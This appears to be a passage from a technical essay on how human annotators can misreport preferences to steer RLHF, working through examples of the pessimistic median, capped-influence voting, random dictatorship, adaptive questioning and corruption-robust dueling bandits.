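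A rule that protects the worst-off annotator has the same weakness. MaxMin-RLHF picks the policy whose lowest reward across annotators is as high as possible. Suppose annotator 2's true weights are (0.5, 0.5). Policy A then gives both annotators 0.50, while policy B gives 0.75 to annotator 1 and 0.375 to annotator 2, so the rule picks A. If annotator 1 claims the weights (1, −1), A appears to give them 0 and the rule picks B instead, which raises their true reward from 0.50 to 0.75.

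### One liar against ten honest annotators

Annotator 2 lost twice as much as annotator 1 gained, but the balance can be far worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case that looks like this with eleven annotators and a maximum weight of 1:

- Ten annotators give the first feature a weight of 0.1 and care about nothing else.
- The eleventh gives the second feature a weight of 1 and cares about nothing else.
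- Response A has almost one unit of the first feature.
- Response B has 0.01 units of the second feature and almost one unit of a third, which nobody cares about.

If everyone is honest, A has a total reward of about 1 and B has 0.01, so A wins. If the eleventh annotator instead claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, B's apparent total rises just above A's. The policy switches to B, which gains the liar 0.01 but leaves everyone else with nothing, so the true total falls from about 1 to 0.01. Shrinking the 0.01 brings the loss in total reward arbitrarily close to 100%.

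The lie works because the other ten annotators have no opinion on the third feature, so nothing offsets the claim. If each of them had given it a weight of −0.1, the lie would have failed. The lie also depends on the rule allowing annotators to claim stronger preferences than most of them hold. A maximum weight of 0.1 would have stopped it, but would also have understated the preferences of anyone who does feel strongly.

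Equal leverage does not protect against misreporting. If all eleven annotators answer the same comparisons, each has a total share and a directional share of about 1/11. One false report can therefore move the average weight on the third feature by at most 1/11, or about 0.09. That is as large as the average weight on the first feature, which comes from ten annotators with mild preferences.

### Why no strategyproof rule can promise good results

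Averaging is not the only rule with this problem, and neither is Borda count, which ordinary preference training resembles. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for any strategyproof rule, there are preferences under which it achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of annotators. For 40 annotators, about as many as InstructGPT had, that is 2.5%. The proof turns training into voting:

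1. Take any election with k voters and several candidates. Turn it into a training problem with one prompt, where each candidate is a response with a feature of its own. Each voter becomes an annotator whose reward is 1 for their first choice, just under 1 for their second, and close to zero for the rest, in the right order.
2. Apply the training rule to this problem and declare the response it picks the winner of the election. If annotators can't gain by lying to the training rule, voters can't gain by lying in the election.
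3. Apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting from the 1970s. If at least three candidates can win and no voter can ever gain by lying, then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their first choice.
4. Suppose the rule is a dictatorship. Let the dictator rank A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The rule picks A, for a total reward of about 1, although B would have given almost k.
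5. Suppose instead that only two responses can ever win. Let all annotators agree with each other and rank both of those responses below second place. The rule then picks something that is worth almost nothing to anyone.

Choosing at random doesn't help, because a later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof lottery can only mix dictatorships with rules that each choose from a fixed pair of candidates. Suppose four annotators each have a different favourite, but all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. Picking a dictator at random gives one annotator a reward of 1 and the others almost nothing, an average of about 0.25, while the shared second choice would give each of them 0.99. The proof includes so many possible second choices that a rule limited to two candidates will rarely pick the shared one.

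This is a result about the worst case. A dictatorship does no harm if everyone agrees, and little harm if they nearly agree. It also depends on four assumptions:

- Annotators may rank the responses in any order. Step 1 needs this, because the theorem covers only rules that accept every possible ranking.
- The policy has to choose among separate responses and can't adjust one feature while leaving the others alone.
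- Money can't change hands.
- Lying must never pay, even by a tiny amount, and even for someone who knows what everyone else will answer. Paid contractors rarely know that, so strategyproofness asks for more than a developer may need.

### A median of separate fits

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by changing the second and fourth assumptions. Their rule, the pessimistic median, works in four steps:

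1. Fit separate weights to each annotator's answers by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw a region of plausible weights around each fit. Its size is proportional to √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features.
3. Pick one plausible set of weights for each annotator and take the median weight of every feature. Do this for all possible picks, which gives a set of plausible medians.
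4. Choose the policy whose lowest reward over that set is as high as possible.

Suppose five annotators assign religious consolation weights of −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The mean and the median are both 0.1, so the policy should offer more religious consolation. If the first annotator claims a weight of −3, the mean falls to −0.38, and a policy based on the mean would offer less. The median stays at 0.1. The first annotator can change the median only by claiming a weight above 0.1, which would raise it when they want it lower.

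This makes honesty optimal when the fits are exact and the policies satisfy what Kleine Buening and colleagues call the hyperrectangle assumption, which is that a policy can set the average amount of each feature anywhere within its range, regardless of the others. The best policy then sets every feature with a positive median to its maximum and every feature with a negative median to its minimum. Only the signs of the medians matter, so annotators gain nothing by trading one feature against another.

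When features come in fixed bundles, annotators can again gain from such trades. For example, three annotators with weights (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, 1) might compare responses A and B from the first example. The median weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give A a reward of 0.50 and B a reward of 0.45, so the policy picks A. The first annotator prefers B, which is worth 0.75 to them against 0.70 for A. If they claim not to care about practical advice, its median weight falls to 0.2 and A's reward falls to 0.40, so the policy picks B.

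The assumption is strong for language models. A response with more practical advice also tends to be longer, so a policy can't set advice and brevity independently. The features must also match the independent choices. Features from inside a language model usually mix several traits, and choosing different axes would give different medians.

The argument also fails under a KL penalty, because the policy then depends on the size of the median and not just its sign. In the five-annotator example, the annotator with the middle weight of 0.1 could report 0.9, which raises the median to 0.3. With β = 0.1 and two responses that differ by one unit of consolation, the policy's odds for the more consoling response rise from 2.7 times the reference odds to 20 times. The annotator would prefer this outcome if they cared only about reward and not about the penalty.

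### What each annotator's own questions must cover

With a limited number of labels, the fits contain errors, so annotators again have a small incentive to lie, even under the hyperrectangle assumption. Suppose four annotators have strong views on a feature and are evenly split, so that a fifth, with a weight of 0.1, decides the median. After 100 comparisons that differ by one unit of the feature, the standard error of that weight is 0.2, so a plausible range of two standard errors either way typically runs from −0.3 to 0.5. Because the range includes both positive and negative values, the pessimistic policy stays neutral on the feature.

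If the fifth annotator answers as though their weight were 1, the range typically runs from 0.55 to 1.45. The policy now turns the feature all the way up, which is worth 0.1 to them. With 10,000 comparisons, honest answers would give a range of about 0.06 to 0.14 and the same policy, so exaggerating would gain them nothing. Such exaggeration is fairly harmless because it only makes the annotator's true direction clearer. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their welfare guarantee still holds when annotators exaggerate this way.

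Their bound on what annotator i can gain by lying is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gain ≤ C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The coverage term κᵢ is the largest value of √(vᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ v) over all possible policies. Here v is the average feature vector of a policy's responses, and Σᵢ is the average of z zᵀ over annotator i's comparisons. The factor C depends on the smallest possible p(1 − p), so it grows quickly when rewards can be large.

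Neither κᵢ nor anything else in the bound depends on the answers. The developer can compute κᵢ before labelling starts, and the annotator can't change it by lying. For 100 comparisons that each differ by one unit of one feature, and policies that can set both features anywhere from −1 to 1, it comes out as follows:

| Religious comparisons | Practical comparisons | Coverage term κᵢ |
|---|---|---|
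| 50 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 90 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 99 | 10 |
| 0 | 100 | infinite |

Guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset usually require the data to cover only the best policy, because a pessimistic rule avoids policies on which there is little data. Ensuring that no annotator gains by lying takes broader coverage. Honesty has to be the best choice whatever the other annotators report, and their reports could lead to almost any final policy, so annotator i's own questions must be informative about every policy that could result. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that a weaker guarantee, that honesty is the best choice when everyone else is honest too, requires the questions to cover only the policy that honest answers would produce.

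Minimising κᵢ is a form of G-optimal design, with policies in place of candidate comparisons and one annotator's questions in place of the whole dataset. This is far more demanding than making the dataset as a whole well designed. Giving a specialist in pastoral care all the religious comparisons and no others leaves M unchanged, but makes κᵢ infinite for both the specialist and everyone else. Annotators can't lie about a feature that never comes up in their questions, so an infinite bound doesn't mean that they will gain by lying. But their plausible weights for that feature are unbounded, which makes the median weight for it very uncertain.

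Each annotator also has to answer at least as many comparisons as there are features, or Σᵢ has no inverse. The median annotator in Community Alignment answered 67, so at least half the annotators could support no more than 67 features. In PRISM the median was 19. Adding a small ridge term to Σᵢ makes it invertible but doesn't supply the missing information.

The rule has two further costs, which appear in the bound on lost welfare. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the loss is at most

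√(d/k) + k · κ* · √(d/n)

where κ* measures how well the worst-covered annotator's questions inform the best policy. To keep the second term constant while doubling the number of annotators, each of them has to answer four times as many comparisons, which makes eight times as many labels in total. The factor of k may be an artefact of the proof, since the known lower bound is only of order √(d/n).

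The first term is the loss from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as more annotators join. But the proof assumes that the median approaches the mean, which doesn't happen when preferences are lopsided. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many people the developer asks. The median ignores how strongly the minority feels, which is also why the minority can't shift it by exaggerating.

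Because the constant C is loose, a developer who wants a better estimate of the gain could simulate the annotators and search for the false weights that gain the most. Such a search can miss the best false weights. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes this problem for auctions designed by neural networks, where some rules looked safe in training but failed against a stronger search.

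### Three other ways to limit a liar

The median reduces the incentive to lie. Three other approaches limit a liar's effect or reward honesty. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) caps how far any person can move any score. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) settles each choice the model will face by a separate vote. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) continually adjusts people's weights according to how accurate they have been.

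| Rule | What it guarantees | What it gives up | What it needs from the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic median | Lying gains little | Strength of feeling | Each annotator's questions cover every possible policy |
| Capped effect on scores | Removing one person moves no score by more than L | Accuracy on items that few people score | Many people per item, with items in common |
| A vote on each choice | Lying never pays if the developer knows everyone's reported weights | Strength of feeling | Questions that match the choices the model will face |
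| Weights based on accuracy | Honesty earns the most weight | Equal influence | Questions with answers that someone can check |

### Capping the effect on each score

Allouah and colleagues call a voting rule L-Lipschitz resilient if discarding one voter's scores changes any item's result by at most L. A group of k malicious voters can then change any item's result by at most kL. Neither the mean nor the median has this property. If only one person has scored an item, that person's score is the median, and they can set it to anything. The same thing happens in preference data when one annotator alone controls a direction.

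Their remedy for a single item is a median with a penalty. It returns the value of x that minimises

x²/(2L) + sum over voters of |x − their score|

Each voter pulls on x with a force of at most 1, however extreme their score. With L = 0.1, a lone voter who gives an item a score of 100 moves it from 0 to 0.1. Honest voters face the same limit, so five people who all give a score of 1 produce a result of 0.5, and it takes ten to reach 1.

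An annotator who replaces honest scores with dishonest ones can move each item's score by up to 2L, and the difference between two items by up to 4L. If a developer used these scores as rewards with β = 0.1, a cap of L = 0.1 would still let one person multiply the policy's odds between two items by e⁴, or about 55. Lowering L to 0.01 would keep that factor below 1.5.

A tighter cap needs more people. The full algorithm, Mehestan, also corrects for people who use the scale differently, by comparing how they scored the items they have in common. Allouah and colleagues prove that it recovers unanimous preferences once enough people have scored each item, and the sufficient number is

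(8/L) · (largest true difference between items / smallest true difference)²

If the largest difference is four times the smallest, this comes to 1,280 people per item for L = 0.1 and 12,800 for L = 0.01. These numbers are sufficient, but Allouah and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could require fewer people. In their simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, L = 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and improved it when some voters were malicious.

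The cap ensures that an annotator who misreports can move a score only a little. It doesn't make honesty the best strategy, and Allouah and colleagues leave strategyproofness as an open question.

Their rule uses scores, but a similar limit exists for comparisons. In *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) prove that with a Gaussian prior on the rewards and answers on a bounded scale, one more comparison has a limited effect on each estimated reward. Because the limit applies to each comparison rather than each person, an annotator with 6,800 comparisons, like the prolific HH crowdworkers, could have up to 6,800 times as much effect as the limit for one comparison. The developer would therefore also need to limit how many comparisons one person answers.

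### A vote on each choice

Wojtowicz and colleagues start from the choices that a model will face in use, each between two responses with feature difference z. They summarise a model with weights θ by its impact:

ψ(θ) = average over those choices of z · (σ(z·θ) − 1/2)

The vector ψ records how much of each feature the model provides compared with flipping a coin. An annotator's welfare is their own weights multiplied by ψ, so misreporting can help them only by changing ψ.

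Under this rule, annotators report their weights, and the developer uses them only to work out which response each person would pick in each choice. Each choice then goes to a vote, under any voting rule in which extra support never hurts a response. Lying about a choice can only push the result away from the response the annotator prefers. Exaggerating has no effect because the vote ignores how strongly they prefer it, so honest reporting is always optimal.

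This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because each vote has just two options and the theorem applies only when there are at least three. But the results of separate votes can form a cycle, as in the earlier example where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To write one reply, a chatbot must break the cycle, and the guarantee doesn't cover that step.

One rule of this kind is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random with preset probabilities and makes the choice that person would make. A single model that answers with the right probabilities can reproduce the rule's average effect, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary training, which fits a reward model to everyone's pooled labels, has the same impact as picking one of each question's labellers at random and copying their answer, provided the training questions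 have the same mix as the choices in use. An annotator's voting power on a question is therefore their share of its labels. If each annotator's share is the same on every question (as when everyone answers every question equally often) and all answers are perfectly consistent, the result is a random dictatorship and no annotator can gain by lying.

An annotator can gain by exaggerating because honest answers aren't perfectly consistent. Suppose 40 annotators each label a comparison the same number of times. One of them prefers A by 0.2, so under Bradley–Terry they would honestly pick A 55% of the time. Always picking A instead raises the model's chance of choosing it by 45/40, or about 1.1, percentage points. If they preferred A by 3, they would already pick it 95% of the time, and exaggerating would add only 0.1 points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under Bradley–Terry answers a stronger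 exaggeration always beats a weaker one, so no exaggeration is optimal.

The gain is small because the model chooses each response about as often as annotators do. A policy trained with β = 0.1 favors the preferred response much more strongly. If the annotators are otherwise evenly split, the same exaggeration raises the fitted chance of A from 50% to 51.1%, but it raises the policy's chance of choosing A from 50% to 61%. This helps explain why one liar can do so much more damage in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, where the policy always chooses the top response.

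Like the median, random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel. If a few people care a great deal and a large majority mildly disagrees, it mostly follows the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of welfare has no limit. They also estimated the loss from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. In all four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare, because this extreme pattern of preferences didn't occur. The language-model data came from 2,387 Community Alignment annotators, with responses reduced to 15 features. Some of these annotators would still have done better if the model had chosen at random.

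These results leave out the step of estimating weights from a limited number of answers, which creates the remaining incentive to lie under the median rule. They also assume that the developer knows which choices the model will face.

### Rewarding accuracy

Hao and Duan study a platform that asks the same workers questions week after week and later learns the right answers, for instance whether a road was congested. Workers report the probability that a response is correct, and each wants as much weight as possible in the platform's average. After every round, the platform multiplies a worker's weight by

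1 − α · (average squared error of their reports)

Workers scored by squared error do best by reporting honestly. A worker who is 60% sure expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.40 if they report 1. Cruder rules can reward lying. Hao and Duan give the example of a platform that assigns a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and 0 for anything larger. The same worker can then expect a weight of 0.3 for reporting 0.6, and 0.6 for reporting 0.8.

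Over T rounds with N workers, the platform's total squared error provably exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(T · ln N / 2). The median has no such guarantee because it doesn't weight workers by their past accuracy. If the checks are wrong with probability up to ε, a worker's most profitable misreport differs from the truth by at most ε.

This rule concentrates influence, which is the opposite of what a developer who wants to limit individual influence needs. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. Weighting by accuracy makes sense for traffic reports, where everyone is estimating the same fact, but questions about how to comfort a grieving person have no official answer to check against. A developer who used agreement with the majority instead would give dissenters less weight and teach annotators to predict each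 other.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proves that a developer can also make honest reporting optimal by charging annotators for the harm their reports do to others. In the first example, annotator 1's lie raised their own reward by 0.25 and lowered annotator 2's by 0.50. A charge of 0.50 would leave annotator 1 worse off for lying, provided that the developer can convert rewards into money and annotators agree to pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

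Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers correlate with those of others, so it needs no charges or official answers. Most schemes make honesty optimal only for someone who wants the highest average score. If the developer pays a bonus for scores above some threshold, lying can improve an annotator's chance of getting it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for questions with two possible answers in which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any threshold. It should work for annotators who care about their pay, but someone who mainly wants to change the policy may be willing to earn less.

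## What changes when annotators' answers or prompts determine later questions?

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their guarantees for comparisons the developer fixed in advance, so an annotator can influence the policy only by changing the estimate. Under adaptive selection, an answer also helps determine which comparisons come next. The next comparison can reveal how other people answered, and a strategic annotator can use that information. Annotators who write their own prompts choose their questions directly. Leverage takes the questions as given, so it measures only the effect on the estimate.

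### One false answer in a knockout

Suppose a developer wants to find the best of eight responses to a prompt and runs a knockout with one label per match. The knockout takes seven comparisons, with four in the first round, two in the second and one in the final. Response A has a reward 2 higher than each of the others, so an honest annotator picks it 88% of the time.

If the annotator in A's first match lies, A is eliminated. No later comparison involves A, so no honest answer can correct the mistake. The lie also changes two later questions, because another response takes A's place in the second round and a response other than A reaches the final.

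With three annotators per match, which takes 21 labels, a liar decides a match only when the other two disagree, which happens 21% of the time here. The table gives A's chance of winning the knockout.

| Labels per match | Everyone is honest | A liar votes against A in the first match | The same liar votes in all of A's matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 89% | 72% | 47% |

The protection is weaker in near-ties, where two honest annotators disagree about half the time. Eliminating a response only after two defeats takes fewer labels (14 or 15) and prevents any single answer from removing A. However, one person who judges two of A's matches could still remove it.

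Leverage doesn't reveal the problem, because the lie that eliminated A has the same leverage as an honest answer in a match between two weak responses. When seven comparisons connect eight responses, only one chain of comparisons links any two responses, so with one label per match, every label has leverage 1.

How much annotators can influence later questions depends on the selection rule. Their answers have no effect on a greedy D-optimal rule that uses fixed features and omits the p(1 − p) term. Rules based on predicted probabilities or reward gaps use all the answers so far. In online training, annotators also influence the questions indirectly, because their earlier answers help train the policy that generates the next responses.

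### When a question reveals other people's answers

Voting theorists studied this problem long before RLHF. In *Vote Elicitation*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) consider an organiser who asks voters one at a time until the remaining votes can't change the winner. They describe the organiser's plan as a tree in which each branching point is a voter to ask, with one branch for every possible vote, and each path ends when the winner is settled.

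In the main example, three voters each approve any number of the candidates a, b and c. The candidate with the most approvals wins, and ties are broken at random. An honest voter approves every candidate worth at least 0.5 to them.

- Voter 1 approves only a or only c, with equal probability.
- Voter 2 approves only c or both b and c, with equal probability.
- Voter 3 values a at 1, b at 0.25 and c at 0, so an honest vote approves only a.

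The only doubtful choice is whether voter 3 should also approve b. The four rows below are equally likely.

| Voter 1 approves | Voter 2 approves | Result if voter 3 is honest | Result if voter 3 also approves b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | a wins, worth 1 | a wins, worth 1 |
| a | b and c | a wins, worth 1 | a and b tie, worth 0.625 |
| c | c | c wins, worth 0 | c wins, worth 0 |
| c | b and c | c wins, worth 0 | b and c tie, worth 0.125 |

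If all three vote at once, voter 3 expects 0.50 from voting honestly and 0.44 from the lie. Honest voting is then a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, meaning that no voter expects to gain by lying if the others are honest.

Suppose the organiser wants to save effort. The quickest plan is to ask voter 1 first, then voter 2 if voter 1 approved c and voter 3 otherwise. The organiser asks the remaining voter only if the winner is still unclear. With honest voters, this takes 2.25 votes on average instead of 3.

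But voter 3 can now infer the other votes from their place in the queue. If voter 3 comes second, voter 1 must have approved a, so voting honestly is best for voter 3. If voter 3 comes third, the last row of the table must apply, and approving b raises voter 3's expected payoff from 0 to 0.125 but cuts voter 1's from 1 to 0.5. Honest voting is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and voter 3 has gained influence by voting late. Conitzer and Sandholm object that people who vote later get undue weight and that dishonest votes can lead to a worse outcome for the group.

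They prove that the organiser can avoid adding any incentive to lie if voters learn nothing except that it is their turn. Each voter then has to settle on one vote to cast whenever the organiser asks, as if everyone voted at once, so the equilibria are the same. In the example, voter 3 would no longer know which row applied, so a lie that would gain 0.125 in the fourth row would risk losing 0.375 in the second. Hiding the order is difficult in practice, though, because voters can at least see when the organiser contacts them.

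Even hiding the order doesn't prevent strategic voting if the organiser asks about one candidate at a time. In another example, voter 2 values candidate a at 1, b at 0.75 and c at 0, so an honest vote approves both a and b. Under the efficient plan, the organiser first asks voter 2 about b if voter 1 rejected a, and about a if voter 1 approved a. If the first question is about a, voter 2 can therefore infer that an honest vote would produce a tie between a and b, and that rejecting b would let candidate a win outright.

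The remedy is a plan that Conitzer and Sandholm call nondivulging. A voter's next question may depend only on that voter's own earlier answers, although whether the organiser asks it may depend on everyone's answers. If voters see only their own questions and the order they come in, the equilibria are again the same as when everyone votes at once. The organiser can still stop early but can't tailor a voter's questions to other voters' answers, so the plan may take longer.

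### What carries over to preference data

A knockout tournament violates this condition because an annotator who knows the first-round pairings and is asked to compare B with C in the second round learns that B beat A. Active learning usually violates it too, because the developer refits the model to everyone's answers before choosing the next comparison. To satisfy the condition, a developer could give each annotator a list of comparisons written in advance and use other people's answers only to decide when to stop.

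The guarantee itself doesn't apply to reward models, because it depends on the shorter process producing the same winner as a full vote. Every additional label shifts a reward model's fit a little, so the remaining labels always matter, and an annotator whose answers affect when labelling stops also affects the result. Annotators also make mistakes, whereas the voters in these examples know their preferences and answer without error. Finally, the theorem rules out only *new* reasons to lie, so an annotator who could gain by exaggerating under fixed questions still can.

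However, the voters in the example know the plan, the voting rule and how likely the others are to vote each way. A contractor who sees a few dozen of 200,000 comparisons can infer little about anyone else's answers. An and Du describe annotators who understand the aggregation rule as strategic agents, which suggests that the risk is greatest in small, transparent projects where a few people judge the same responses in several rounds.

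### Avoiding questions that reward a lie

An organiser can avoid questions that someone could benefit from answering falsely, instead of hiding information. *Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) studies elections by Borda count in which the organiser asks one voter at a time to compare two candidates. Before each question, the voter learns which candidates can still win.

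Suppose a voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, but A can no longer win. Under the Borda rule, an honest ranking gives A three points, B two and C one, putting B one point ahead of C. If the voter falsely ranks B above A, B gets three points and leads C by two, which doubles the voter's effect on the contest between B and C. Ordinary preference training resembles a Borda count, so a similar lie could work there.

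The organiser limits such lies by checking that each voter's answers are consistent. If a voter has said that A beats B and B beats C, the organiser infers that A beats C and doesn't ask, so a liar has to keep to a single ranking. Naamani-Dery and colleagues prove that a voter can gain from lying about two candidates only if the voter truly ranks at least one of them above all the possible winners or below all of them. A voter therefore can't gain by lying about two candidates who can both still win.

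A "careful" organiser asks safe questions whenever it can. In tests on four real datasets, voters could rarely manipulate the outcome, even with an ordinary organiser, and manipulation had little effect. The careful organiser reduced manipulation further but needed more questions.

The model counts a lie as manipulation only if it can't backfire, which excludes the lie in the knockout. An annotator whose favourite is H might vote for B over A to remove H's strongest rival, but B could then beat H. A strategic annotator may well accept that risk, so the low rates of manipulation in these tests are probably a lower bound.

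*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) applies a similar idea to a different kind of manipulation. Its setting resembles hiring, where applicants may alter their features, such as the contents of a CV, to get a positive classification. An expert can supply an applicant's true label, but at a cost. The algorithm requests labels only for applicants it has classified as negative who are close to its decision boundary. Anyone who could have altered their features to get a positive result, and found it worthwhile, would have done so. Applicants still classified as negative have therefore reported their true features.

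To get within ε of the best linear classifier's error, the algorithm needs about d · ln(1/ε) labels, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. Cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% about doubles the number of labels. The best known algorithms achieve a similar rate without manipulation. The main proof assumes that true features are spread uniformly over a ball, that the algorithm knows what manipulation costs, and that the fraction of labels inconsistent with the best classifier is small enough.

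The result doesn't apply directly to preference data, where the people who might manipulate supply the labels. Symmetry is another difference. The algorithm can ignore applicants classified as positive because each has a mirror image on the negative side that provides the same information. If strategic annotators care most about religious consolation and the developer avoids that topic, comparisons on other topics don't provide the missing information.

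### Subjects who steer their own questionnaires

Experimental economists have to worry about steering because subjects' choices determine their pay. Echenique and Prasad (2019) give an example in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*. A subject thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. In each of two rounds, they have $1 to spend on two kinds of ticket, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it stays dry. They can buy fractions of a ticket. In the first round, both kinds cost $1. To find out how strong the subject's belief is, the experimenter then makes whichever kind they bought twice as expensive as the other. At the end, the experimenter picks one round at random and pays the subject for that round.

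| | First round | Price of a dry ticket in the second round | Dry tickets bought in the second round | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest subject | Buys a dry ticket | $1.33 | 0.75 | $0.61 |
| Strategic subject | Buys a rain ticket | $0.67 | 1.5 | $0.68 |

The strategic subject accepts a worse bet in the first round to get a better price in the second. The experimenter wrongly concludes that the subject thinks rain is more likely than not. If only the second round counted, the lie would double the subject's expected payment.

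Similar incentives arise when an experimenter raises an offer until the subject accepts it. Suppose the alternative to the offer is an even chance of $1 or nothing, the offers rise in steps of 10 cents, and one of the subject's choices, picked at random, determines the payment. Someone who cares only about the average payment first prefers the offer to the gamble at 60 cents. Accepting then gives an expected payment of 52 cents, but holding out until the offer reaches $1 raises that to 55 cents.

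There is evidence that online workers use their answers to influence which tasks they get when they can see the benefit. Hao and Duan cite findings that a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, misstated their demographics, experience or devices in screening questions to get access to better-paid tasks.

Echenique and Prasad show that adaptive questions and honest answers can be compatible if the experimenter designs the payment carefully. For rising offers, a payment that depends only on the subject's final decision makes it safe to search by repeatedly halving the range. The experimenter can then find the subject's price to within a cent of a dollar in about seven questions. For beliefs about n possible events, they give an algorithm based on pairwise choices that limits the gain from lying to τ and the error to ε. The number of questions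 is of order

n^(3/2) · log n · max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ))

This is only slightly more than a fast method needs, though subjects could exploit the fast method. For preferences in general, their method searches exhaustively, and the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

The Prince method prevents steering in another way. Before the session, the experimenter randomly draws the one choice that will count and seals it in an envelope, which the subject holds. The subject's answers are instructions to the experimenter about what to pick in that choice. Later questions may still depend on earlier answers, but the subject gains nothing by steering them because the contents of the envelope can't change.

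Complexity also offers some protection against manipulation. In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues use an algorithm that designs each question to provide as much information as possible about a subject's attitudes to risk and delay. Few subjects could work out how to exploit such an algorithm, but subjects also couldn't check that answering honestly was in their interest.

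Such payments won't deter an annotator who mainly wants to change the policy, but a developer could still borrow the idea of choosing comparisons with one set of answers and using another set for the final fit. One group of annotators would answer adaptively chosen comparisons, and a different group would then answer the same ones. Zhao and Jun's algorithm already collects a second set of answers for statistical reasons. A strategic annotator in the first group could still affect which comparisons the developer asked, but not the answers used in the fit. Using two groups roughly doubles the number of labels.

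### How much damage can false answers do?

A dueling bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks two responses, observes which one an annotator prefers, and uses the result to choose the next pair. Its regret is the total shortfall of the responses it picked compared with the best one. Some versions have a guarantee that holds even if up to C answers are false.

A guarantee against false feedback depends on what the adversary knows. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes a weak adversary, who decides on the false feedback before the algorithm makes its choice, from a strong one, who decides afterwards. Annotators see the comparison before they answer, so a guarantee for preference data should cover strong adversaries. Even a small number of false answers can mislead ordinary bandit algorithms. *Robust Direct Preference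 Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reviews attacks on several kinds of bandit, including dueling bandits, and reaches a similar conclusion. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that treating every source of feedback as perfectly reliable can lead to higher regret than necessary.

Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, consider K separate responses, one of which beats each of the others more than half the time. Their algorithm keeps some chance of picking every response, so a response that loses early can recover, which it couldn't in a knockout. They prove that C false answers add at most 2C to the regret bound. In an earlier bound by Agarwal and colleagues, this added term was of order K²C/Δ, where Δ is the best response's win rate against its closest rival minus 50%. With eight responses,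 Δ = 0.1 and ten false answers, the added term falls from the order of 6,400 to at most 20.

The rest of the bound, which applies even without false answers, is much larger. If the best response beats each of the other seven 60% of the time, it is about 4,800 after a million comparisons. After 10,000 comparisons it is about 3,500, but an algorithm that never picked the best response would have a regret of only 1,000. The guarantee is therefore uninformative for a typical labelling project, even if the algorithm works well in practice. In simulations with ten responses and 20% or 40% of answers flipped at random, the algorithm did better than the alternatives, but all the algorithms got considerably worse.

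Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, treat the case closest to reward modelling. The reward is linear in d features, the prompt changes every round, and a strong adversary may flip up to C of the T answers. The algorithm gives each answer the weight

min(1, α / √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z))

where Σ is a version of the information matrix for the answers so far. The square root approximates the standard error of the reward difference, so the answers with the most potential to move the fit get the least weight. With 100 features and 20 false answers, α is about 0.5 if constants are ignored. An answer to a comparison with a standard error of 1 then counts half, while one with a standard error of 0.25 counts in full.

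These weights limit the effect of each false answer on the estimate to about α, measured relative to the estimate's uncertainty, so C false answers can shift the estimate by at most αC. Di and colleagues set α to about √d/C, which limits the total shift to about √d, the same order as the ordinary statistical error. A greedy D-optimal rule selects for the most influential answers, whereas this algorithm discounts them, including honest answers on rare topics.

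The resulting regret is of order (d√T + dC)/κ, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better for every possible link between rewards and choices. κ is a lower limit on p(1 − p). It is about 0.105 if reward differences stay below 2 and 0.018 if they can reach 4. For the Bradley–Terry model, Di and colleagues remove κ from the √T term but not from the C term. A strong adversary can wait for comparisons with an obvious winner, where false answers do the most damage.

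The developer must also guess how many false answers to expect. If the true number exceeds the guess, the guarantee no longer holds and regret can grow in proportion to T. But a very high guess raises the regret even when everyone is honest. Di and colleagues cite a proof that if an algorithm is near-optimal when all answers are honest, it cannot keep regret below order T when a strong adversary falsifies √T or more answers.

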